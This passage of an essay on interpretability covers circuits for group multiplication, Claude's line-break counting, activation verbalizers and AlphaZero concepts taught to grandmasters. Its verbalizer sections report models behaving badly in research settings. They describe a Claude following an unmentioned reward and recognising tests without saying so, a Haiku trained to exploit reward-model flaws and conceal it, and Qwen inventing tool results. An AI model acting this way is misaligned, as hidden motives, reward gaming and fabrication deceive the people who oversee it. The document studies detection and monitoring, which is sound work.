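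*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* gave a different interpretation of similar networks, based on cosets, which are a particular kind of subset of a group. For example, the rearrangements that move the first card to third place form a coset, and there are five such cosets, one for each place the card could go. If one rearrangement moves the first card to third place and the next moves whatever is in third place to fifth, the combination must move the first card to fifth place, which rules out 96 of the 120 possible answers. A network that tracked enough facts of this kind could find the answer without multiplying any matrices.

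The study fully worked out how a network with one hidden layer had learned to combine rearrangements of five or six items. It then checked each property of the proposed circuit with causal experiments, which have their own limits. Even so, it warns that it is extremely difficult to be confident in such conclusions, even though mathematicians have long understood the groups that these rearrangements form.

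The two readings are more similar than they seem, because representation theory can describe any pattern of activity over the elements of a group, just as Fourier analysis can describe any sound as a sum of waves. A pattern that depends only on which coset an element belongs to can be described with only some of the representations. Researchers who analysed a network that used cosets would therefore find that a few representations stood out, and might wrongly think that the network was multiplying matrices, even though they had described its activations correctly.

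Later work also applied cosets to modular addition. On a clock, the hours that leave the same remainder when divided by 3 form a coset, as do those that leave the same remainder when divided by 4. A network could add 10 and 3 using only these remainders. Dividing each number by 3 leaves 1 and 0, which add up to 1. Dividing each by 4 leaves 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and 5 leaves 1 when divided by 4. The only hour that leaves 1 in both cases is 1 o'clock. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that this works when the two divisors have no common factor.

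A prime number such as 59 or 113 can't be split up like this. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks instead use approximate cosets, which are groups of numbers that are close together on one of the circles. Each circle narrows down the answer, and several together pick out a single number. On this account, networks that earlier researchers thought used different methods all follow the same approximate version of the theorem. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues supported a shared method by comparing hundreds of circuits statistically instead of examining one network in detail.

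The first interpretations were partly right and improved over about two years, much as Vaintrob would expect. But the people who improved them knew a lot of group theory, and every idea they used was already in textbooks. Benson-Tilsen could reasonably answer that these networks were never alien in the relevant sense.

### How a Claude model knows where a line ends

Group multiplication is a task mathematicians chose, but a language model also has to solve problems that arise from its own situation, which may be quite unlike a person's. For example, many documents have lines of limited width. People can see when they are running out of room, but a language model's tokens don't indicate how many characters they contain. To predict where a line will break, the model has to count the characters so far on the current line, work out the maximum width from earlier lines and decide whether the next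 word will fit.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a maximum line width. In one example, the maximum was 50 characters. After 42 characters, Claude identified "aluminum" as the likely next word. The word needs ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight were left, so Claude predicted a line break.

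The researchers first tried probes and interventions but made little progress because, they later explained, they hadn't known what to look for. For instance, they hadn't distinguished the number of characters so far in a line from the line's width, or expected Claude to store the width only at line breaks. They made more progress after using a relative of the sparse autoencoder to find features. The features were confusing at first too, because dozens of them seemed vaguely related to line breaks. Their roles became clear only when the researchers wrapped ordinary prose at known widths, from 15 to 150 characters.

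Ten features tracked the number of characters so far. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65. Several were usually active at once, to different degrees, which suggested that they were points along a continuous curve. The researchers averaged Claude's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a curve that twists through about six dimensions and looks something like a spiral.

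A curve has two advantages over a straight line, although a straight line would seem simpler and a linear probe could predict the count very well, with an r² of 0.985. First, fitting 150 positions on a straight line would mean either crowding them together or using very large numbers. Second, Claude has to compare the count with the line width, and attention heads compare two things by multiplying their numbers and adding the products. If the count and the width were each a single number, their product would keep growing instead of peaking where they were nearly equal. On a curve, a head can rotate one set of positions so that the result is highest when the count is slightly below the width. The cosine scores for modular addition peak at the right answer for much the same reason.

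A single attention head doesn't measure the remaining space precisely enough. The researchers describe one that responds about equally with 5 characters left and with 17. Other heads respond most strongly at different distances, and together the heads give a precise estimate. Claude represents the length of the next word along directions nearly perpendicular to those for the remaining space, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

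To test this account, the researchers removed the six dimensions from an early layer. This had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced Claude's count with the average activation for a different count, which changed whether Claude predicted a line break. After finding the first head that compares the count with the width, they correctly predicted that there must be others.

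The researchers also used what they had learned to create a kind of optical illusion. The heads that help with counting normally attend to the previous line break, but the researchers noticed that these heads sometimes attended to the characters "@@" instead. Programmers' records of changes to code use "@@" as a marker, and a line count might sensibly restart there. When the researchers put "@@" into the passage about aluminium, where it had no such meaning, it drew the heads' attention away from the line break, and Claude stopped predicting line breaks reliably. Most of the 180 pairs of characters they tried had a much smaller effect. This is impressive evidence, because the circuit led the researchers to a mistake that few people would have thought to look for.

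The researchers borrowed several ideas from neuroscience to describe what they found. Mice have place cells, which are active when the animal is in a particular place, and boundary cells, which are active at particular distances from a wall. Claude's features for the current position and for the approaching end of the line behave similarly. The features for higher counts also cover wider ranges, just as animals' sense of number becomes less precise for larger numbers. Mice and language models have very little in common, so the resemblance is some evidence that keeping track of a position tends to produce similar solutions, and that ideas from outside AI research will sometimes fit what researchers find in models.

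This case gives some support to both sides of the original dispute. The features came from the data, and the researchers doubt that they could have understood the circuit without them. But they also knew what any solution had to do, because people can think through the problem of fitting words on a line themselves. When they found a feature for the number of characters remaining, they could see why Claude would need it. This is close to Benson-Tilsen's advice to work on the same problem as the machine.

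Other researchers have looked for the same structure in models that anyone can download. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with Anthropic's, so the details may differ between models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found features with similar peaks at particular positions, but their automatic labels often failed to describe what the features did in the counting. Someone with only the labels would probably not have found the algorithm.

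Even for this small task, the account is incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how Claude combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles a next word that takes up several tokens. They also warn that their approach takes a lot of researchers' time and suits quantities that people can already measure. Probes have much the same limitation. For the parts of the computation that deal with meaning, such as choosing "aluminum", the researchers relied on features and their labels.

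## Translating activations into ordinary language

Researchers can train a language model to take an activation directly as input and write a description of it, instead of labelling a feature from the inputs that activate it. They call this model a verbalizer and usually make it from a copy of the target, the model they want to read.

A copy of a language model might be able to read activations that people can't, because it shares the original's context. The copy starts with the same parameters, so its later layers would use a given activation in much the same way. In Benson-Tilsen's terms, the copy can have a close twin of whatever the activation represents.

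But the copy shares only the lasting part of the context, since it normally receives the activation from a single token and not the rest of the conversation. It also needs training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which copies wrote nonsense at first because they had never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a token. The person reading the description also still has a human mind, so if it mentions a penalty, they have to work out how expecting a penalty affects the target.

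*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared two verbalizers on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, using six kinds of question, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. The verbalizer made from Llama itself answered 41% to 84% correctly, depending on the kind of question. The one made from Ministral, a model of similar size from another company, answered 0% to 20% correctly, even though the researchers had trained it on Llama's activations. This fits the idea that a shared context helps, but the Ministral verbalizer may just have needed more training to handle a different numerical format, since vec2vec showed that some models' embeddings can be converted into each other's.

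### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions about an activation. To train one, researchers need activations whose contents they already know. For example, they might take a conversation in which a user asks for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics and record an activation from later in the conversation. They then ask the oracle how the assistant is engaging the user and train it to answer that the assistant is presenting paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

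Afterwards, people can ask questions whose answers they don't know, such as whether the model represents its situation as a test, but the oracle has to generalise from cases where researchers knew the answer to cases where nobody does. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their oracles' scores by up to 10 percentage points. Asked about a model's answer to a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated explanation about making a brand name memorable.

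### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder avoids the need for known answers. It tests each description by whether a second model can use it to rebuild the activation:

1. Researchers run the target on some text and record the activation h at one token.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed request to describe an activation, with h inserted in place of one of the request's tokens. It writes a few short paragraphs.
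3. A second network, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces an activation ĥ. It is a copy of the target's layers up to the one that h came from, with a final step that turns its own activation into ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the reconstructor produces (0.6, 0.6, 0.2) from one description, the squared error is 0 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If it produces (0, 1, 0) from another, the error is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.40. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first, while ordinary training trains the reconstructor to produce a vector closer to h from the same text.

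Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure an autoencoder's overall success by comparing its average error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the autoencoder explains 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 70%, of the variation. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 60% to 80%.

Minimizing the squared error doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so the researchers began by training both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Claude only a piece of text and had it imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of it. This training brought the explained variation to 30–40% and gave the verbalizer a readable style, which it kept. During reinforcement learning, a penalty also discouraged the verbalizer from moving too far from its starting point. The researchers acknowledge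 that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

### What the descriptions revealed about Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about someone who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". Claude ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that Claude had planned the rhyme.

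The researchers checked this by changing the rabbit in the description to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation. When this change was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were clumsy.

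In another experiment, Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. Claude nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and made the corresponding change to the activation, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit didn't insert the words the researchers wanted to see in the output. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it in the public version of Claude.

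The descriptions have also led researchers to causes of a model's behavior that lie outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Long before the switch, the descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker, sometimes before the message contained any plausible clue. Researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. With an activation oracle, they would have struggled to think of the right question, and a yes when asked whether the user seemed Russian would have been less convincing than a description that mentioned Russian unprompted.

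Anthropic's safety tests put Claude in invented situations, and the results could be misleading if Claude behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such recognition in 16% of tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned it in its output. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations.

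The researchers took descriptions from 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any description referred to a test, so these percentages don't measure how strongly Claude believed anything. If each description independently had a 0.35% chance of referring to a test, about 16% of responses would be counted. The comparison with real conversations is more informative, because the researchers used the same procedure there.

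The measure also changed as expected in experiments. Rewriting problems to look more like real requests generally lowered it and never raised it. Strengthening a direction associated with being tested raised the measure, and weakening that direction lowered it. In a blackmail test, however, the method found fewer signs that Claude recognized the test than Claude's written reasoning contained. Most of the 50 tokens described were far from where Claude mentioned its suspicion, and even the descriptions of tokens next to that point didn't mention it. So a description can miss something that the model is about to write.

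Even an accurate description of Claude's activations does not show how what it describes affects Claude's behaviour. Some descriptions of activations on SWE-bench problems named the benchmark, but Claude might recognise a benchmark and still solve the problem exactly as it otherwise would.

### Finding a hidden motive

Anthropic also used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had given a hidden motive. They first trained it on documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study that listed 52 flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

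A second Claude model had to explain the odd behaviour of this version of Haiku. Without access to the training data, the second model found the underlying motive 12% to 15% of the time when it could use a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them. By contrast, the verbalizer sometimes described the chocolate as an example of a known bias in reward models.

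The verbalizer's own training data for this task didn't include the fictitious documents. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had the same knowledge in its parameters, which is the advantage a shared context should give. The investigator still failed at least 85% of the time, and the results depended heavily on the choice of layer. Autoencoders for a later layer described particular habits without ever mentioning reward models.

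### Invented details

The descriptions often contain falsehoods. For the couplet about the carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the input. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a source that the passage didn't mention.

People can catch these mistakes by reading the input, but they can't check statements about what the model is planning that way, and those are the statements they most want to rely on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

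Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. One reason may be that a false claim can still help the reconstructor. If a text is about a Korean dynasty, naming the wrong king may bring ĥ closer to h than naming none. Consistent with this, removing a false claim related to the input usually worsened the reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one, though removing a true claim worsened it most.

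### Tests on a smaller model

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) introduces tests based on what people want to learn when they investigate a model. The paper uses Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba.

One group of tests looked for latent knowledge, which is information a model has but can't or won't report. The researchers asked Qwen to guess a blogger's age group, the period when a piece of prose was written, or the native language of an English essay's writer. They gave Qwen either the text itself or only the verbalizer's descriptions of a few of Qwen's activations from reading it. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings they tried.

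A model can easily repeat "the author is probably Japanese" after reading it in a description. The result matters because the information came from Qwen's own activations, and Qwen couldn't use it properly when asked directly. People could also have got this information without examining the activations, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Qwen at inferring the answers from the text. The test therefore shows that a verbalizer can recover information its target doesn't report, but the concepts involved are familiar.

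For the test about hints, the researchers gave Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the misleading square and asked again. A correct answer this time meant that the square had caused the mistake, while the same wrong answer meant that Qwen would have made it anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 had to judge which was the case from the description of the activation at the last square.

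In the fabrication test, Qwen had to do clerical tasks, such as looking up a licence, with a broken tool. The researchers kept the cases where it made up the missing information without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that Qwen represented the information as false. Descriptions of honest passages suggested this only about 1% of the time. But the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare autoencoders.

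They then changed the method in three ways:

- The verbalizer received activations from 28 layers instead of one.
- It also received a weighted summary of the activations at earlier tokens.
- In a short final stage of training, Claude rewarded descriptions whose claims about the text were true and penalised false ones.

The first two changes add context that a single activation lacks. Together, the three changes improved most scores, but not those for hints or for a blogger's age. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what Qwen would have done without a hint. Karvonen and colleagues also found that verbalizers didn't help predict how changing a prompt would affect a model's behaviour.

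Researchers had to keep the reward for accuracy brief, because rewarding a verbalizer for accuracy throughout training made its descriptions safer but less useful. For example, one passage was about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary verbalizer placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, neither of which the passage mentioned. The verbalizer rewarded throughout training avoided this mistake by describing the event only as an academic one involving Korean language or culture.

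All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but two scores fell, one for identifying the period of a piece of prose and one for mentioning a plausible way to solve a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing think such information may contribute less to the reconstruction than other details, so training gradually replaces it. Other scores kept rising, including the one for detecting a concept that the researchers had added to Qwen's activations. A better reconstruction therefore doesn't always produce a more useful description.

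### Reading the activation or guessing from the input

A verbalizer could give correct answers without revealing anything about how the target works. Suppose the target processes the words "United States", and researchers prompt the verbalizer for the country's currency. The verbalizer could recover "United States" from the activation and then produce "dollar" based on its own training. It would give the same answer even if the activation encoded nothing about currency.

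Li and colleagues call information privileged if people can get it only by looking inside the target. To see whether earlier tests had required any, they compared two kinds of verbalizer with a model that saw only the original input. One kind, LIT, has special training in answering questions about activations. The other, Patchscopes, uses a copy of the target without such training. The average scores over the six kinds of question were:

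| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Input only | 64% | 68% |

On average, the verbalizers did no better than a model that was not given the activations. Li and colleagues also trained a network to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations. A model that answered from this reconstructed text did about as well as LIT on most kinds of question, so the activations contained enough of the input text for a model to guess the answers.

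These results show that the tests were unsuitable, but the verbalizers could still have been reading the target's knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore designed another task, in which the verbalizer and the target knew different facts. When the verbalizer knew something that the target didn't, it often answered from its own knowledge. If the verbalizer is a copy of the target, both will usually know the same facts, so researchers can't tell whose knowledge an answer reflects.

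Li and colleagues tested older methods, not natural language autoencoders, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model given the full input would probably do well on most of their own tests too. The game with the hidden motive is harder to explain this way, because the verbalizer sometimes mentioned reward models when the input was just a request for an omelette recipe. It might have drawn on its own copy of the target's knowledge. But a verbalizer with the same background didn't mention reward models at the later layer, which suggests that the activation made a difference.

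The source of the answer matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the target was thinking at a particular moment. It may not matter much to someone checking whether a model has a hidden motive, because the copy and the target have the same knowledge.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a related problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system could predict this, while people watching the video would think the diamond was safe.

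To find out what the system knows, people could train a reporter, a network that reads the system's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases where they were sure of the answer. The reporter could do well by translating what the system knows into human language, but it could do equally well by working out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two methods give the same answers whenever people are right, so the training can't favour translation. They give different answers when people are wrong, which is when an honest report matters most.

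More training examples won't solve this problem if people can label only the cases they understand. Translation might be simple if the system represented the vault in terms much like ours. But very different concepts could make the problem worse, because learning how people form beliefs might then be easier for a reporter than translating.

Activation oracles fit this description closely, because people train them on questions with known answers. Natural language autoencoders are partly protected. If an activation represents that a diamond was stolen, a description of only what the viewers believe would make the activation harder to reconstruct, so training pushes the verbalizer somewhat towards mentioning the theft. The strength of that push depends on how much the theft contributes to the activation. In the first stage of training, the verbalizer also learns to imitate summaries written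 by a model that had only the text, so it starts from an outside reader's guesses.

Bazzani and Mossing's reward for accuracy could have made this worse, because the judge could check claims only against the text and some continuations Qwen had written. They told the judge to ignore anything it couldn't check, including claims about Qwen's inner state. This avoids rewarding claims about Qwen's thoughts merely because they sound plausible, but it doesn't make those claims more accurate.

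### Concepts that have no word

If an activation represents a concept that people don't have, a verbalizer could describe it roughly with existing words, leave it out, or develop a private code that the reconstructor can use but people can't understand.

A rough description may be quite useful. A verbalizer can use several paragraphs, and a phrase such as "like a penalty, but for the reader" might be enough for the reconstructor. But a person might take the words too literally. Language models can also use ordinary words with meanings of their own, as Gemma did when it suggested "lack" for a short answer.

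There is little direct evidence about whether alien concepts can be roughly described, because the published tests use concepts that people can already name. Bazzani and Mossing added 58 concepts to Qwen's activations to see whether the verbalizer would mention them, and all 58 had English names. The altered Haiku's motive was unusual, but it came from documents written in English.

Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, suggest a way to study less familiar concepts. In informal experiments, they gave a verbalizer the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature instead of an activation, and it wrote passable labels for some features. Researchers could try this with features that nobody has managed to label, but they would have to test the results, since the verbalizer will write something for any direction. When Lin and Chanin gave existing labels to the reconstructor, the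 directions it produced were almost always poor matches for the features, perhaps because the method was flawed.

A translation can omit an alien concept with little increase in reconstruction error. Suppose an activation has a squared length of 1, and the concept contributes 0.2 along a direction perpendicular to everything else. Leaving it out adds only 0.04 (0.2²) to the squared error, or 4% of the squared length. Autoencoders that explain 60% to 80% of the variation miss 20% to 40% of it. The omitted concept could still determine what the model does next, because a small part of an activation can have a large effect on later layers.

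The scores that fell while reconstruction improved are evidence that omission happens, at least with familiar concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that some information can't be put into words at all. For instance, a model secretly trained to misbehave after a certain phrase may be unable to name the phrase, although other methods can detect it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares language models to people, who can describe only some of what happens in their brains and have no access to the processing that adjusts their posture. If language models are similar, a copy may be unable to describe much of its own processing, though training it to read activations could help.

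In early experiments where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped the training on summaries, some verbalizers began to write garbled text, a private code, while reconstruction kept improving. To look for a subtler code in the final versions, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French. The reconstructor did nearly as well as before, so it can't have depended much on the exact words or their order. It did much worse when they removed contradictions or cut the text to a few sentences, but those changes also remove information.

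This is good evidence against a code hidden in spelling or word choice, but it doesn't rule out a code in the meaning. For example, the text could name the wrong king. The name would survive translation into French, and the reconstructor could still use it to recover information that a reader wouldn't get from it. The researchers also think that much longer training would probably lead to a private code.

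A verbalizer can also help the reconstructor by copying the input, but copied text doesn't show how the model interpreted it. Bazzani and Mossing tried a version that received activations from 12 tokens in a row, and its descriptions typically repeated about 11 consecutive tokens of the text, compared with about 3 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens, with no description, explained 64% of the variation, while the version with descriptions explained about 80%.

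### Use in practice

Natural language autoencoders take too much computation to run on everything a model does. The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text much longer than 10,000 tokens. Describing an average over many tokens takes less computation, but it works only for information that persists across those tokens. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging made fabrication, which affected a whole passage, easier to detect until the average extended beyond that passage. Averaging also made it harder to find a secret word that Qwen had learned to conceal, because the descriptions revealed the word mainly at the start of an answer.

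Anthropic has nevertheless made this kind of tool a larger part of its work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, which has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and some of Anthropic's production monitors are now based on it. But the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

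Lindsey says the need for verbalizers is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Written reasoning has to use words, even if the model uses some of them oddly, but reasoning that stays in the activations may come to rely more on concepts that a verbalizer can't express well.

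## Teaching humans concepts found in machines

If a system uses a concept that no human word fits, a verbalizer can at best approximate it. Researchers could instead try to teach it to people. In Kim's picture of two overlapping circles, this would enlarge the human circle instead of squeezing the machine's circle into it. Someone who learned the concept would have a twin of it in their own mind, as gemini modeling requires.

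Go players have already learned from the moves of machines, though it took several years. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found such programs' creative moves had helped human players improve. A later experiment with chess started from a program's activations and tried to teach new ideas much faster.

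### Finding a concept nobody has named

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't already have. They described their method in 2023 and published the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025. They treat a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps whoever learns it do a task, and they assume AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction.

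AlphaZero's search program tries out sequences of moves, called lines, and settles on the one it rates best. Suppose it chose a line because of some concept, such as getting its pieces to active squares. Activations along the chosen line should then point further in that concept's direction than activations along a rejected line. The researchers therefore look for a list of numbers v that satisfies

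v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the activation after t moves of the rejected one. If AlphaZero chose its line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the comparison. Many lists satisfy the condition, so they use the one whose entries have the smallest total size. This makes most of the entries zero and removes irrelevant information.

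For example, suppose a layer has three neurons and the lines are two moves long:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 0, 2) |
| After two moves | (2, 4, 1) | (0, 4, 0) |

A list of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in this example the chosen line must score at least 1 higher than the other. With v = (0, 1, 1), the chosen line scores 3 against 2 and then 5 against 4, which meets the requirement. But v = (0.5, 0, 0) also gives a difference of 1 both times, and its entries add up to 0.5 instead of 2. The method would choose this second list, which uses only the first neuron.

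*How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025) reports tests of the method on concepts people already know. For a standard set of strategic themes, the condition held in 90% to 92% of cases on positions not used to find v. Strengthening a theme's direction also made the network solve more puzzles on that theme, so the network seems to use these directions.

To find unknown concepts, the researchers had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself. They picked out 3,974 positions where two versions from late in its training, both stronger than any human, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they then looked for a direction in the network's activations. A layer has thousands of neurons, so many directions can fit a few lines of play from one position but mean nothing in any other.

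### Choosing concepts that are useful and new

Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn each concept. They collected other positions in which the same direction separated the chosen line from a rejected one. The student network was an early version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to copy the final version's moves in some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

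In the reported examples, the student learned much more from a concept's own positions than from random ones. After 50 rounds, it played in these positions at the level of AlphaZero versions trained for tens or hundreds of thousands of steps. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The researchers next filtered the candidates for novelty. They ran AlphaZero's network on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from grandmasters' games. At one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857, which suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack. The researchers tried to rebuild each candidate from the main directions in each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's set always gave the better match. This removed a further 27.1%.

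A concept can pass this test without being new to people. Grandmasters may know an idea but rarely get to use it, or may reject it as too risky. The test also compares the two sets of games only as AlphaZero's network represents them, and that network might not capture distinctions that matter to human players.

The researchers turned the remaining concepts into puzzles whose solutions are AlphaZero's moves. In one of them, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened king. Most players would continue the attack with the rook capture Rxh5. AlphaZero plays Qc1, withdrawing the queen from the attack so that White can regroup on the other side of the board. This looks wrong because it relieves the pressure and gives Black time to prepare, but according to the researchers it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces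 across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles of some kind, took part in the experiment. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

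| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept.

Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation but seems too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so eight rises, three ties and two falls that average 0.85 can't have a standard error below about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still encouraging but much less decisive. If each of the ten changed scores had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the time.

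One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept at first and two of the four afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreats to the same square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can later benefit from giving up the queen for two less valuable pieces, a sacrifice that would lose without that weakness.

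After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". Another idea for the same concept was advancing a pawn in front of White's own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". Other comments included "something new" and "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

### What the grandmasters may have learned

The grandmasters might have improved without learning the particular concepts, since seeing a dozen strange solutions could teach a player to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely for players who already look for unusual ideas routinely. The final puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random.

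Schut notes that the experiment had no comparison with a concept the players hadn't studied, and adds that learning to think more like a chess program would be useful anyway. That is true for winning at chess, but finding out whether people can acquire a specific alien concept requires the comparison. Half the players could study concept A and half concept B, and then everyone could try puzzles on both.

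The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the final phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Schut suspects they fell back on familiar strategies. If so, they had acquired something like AlphaZero's idea, but the rest of their thinking changed its effect, which is the problem Benson-Tilsen describes.

The players already shared an unusually large amount of context with AlphaZero. They knew the rules, had the same aim of winning, had practised for most of their lives and were used to studying with chess programs. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. It also looks for the best move against any opponent, while people often exploit an opponent's weaknesses or shortage of time. These differences are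 small compared with those between a person and a system that has a different goal or perceives a different world.

Even the researchers couldn't say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. They tried to connect AlphaZero's concepts to familiar ones by checking which tended to occur in the same positions. Schut compares this to explaining the Dutch word *gezellig* with "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth". The concept with the provoking bishop had links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But the full map contained 29% of all possible links, so we can learn little from a single link.

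Kim and colleagues suggest another test of whether someone understands a machine's concept: showing them new examples and asking whether the concept applies. The grandmasters had to find the best move, which a strong player can sometimes do for reasons unrelated to the concept. Asking them to sort positions by concept would have tested more directly whether they recognized what AlphaZero's direction represents.

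The method can also miss concepts that a network doesn't represent as a single direction. The teaching filter narrows the selection much further. Many of the candidates it rejected were probably meaningless or already familiar to the student network, but it would also have rejected any concept too foreign for the student to learn in 50 rounds. So the experiment tested people on concepts that had already proved fairly easy to teach.

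Teaching with examples suits chess players, who traditionally learn from puzzles, but it doesn't always work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which people couldn't reliably work out a concept about relationships from examples, but could apply it to new cases once they had the definition a machine learning program had found. People may need words as well as examples to learn some concepts.

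### The case for new words

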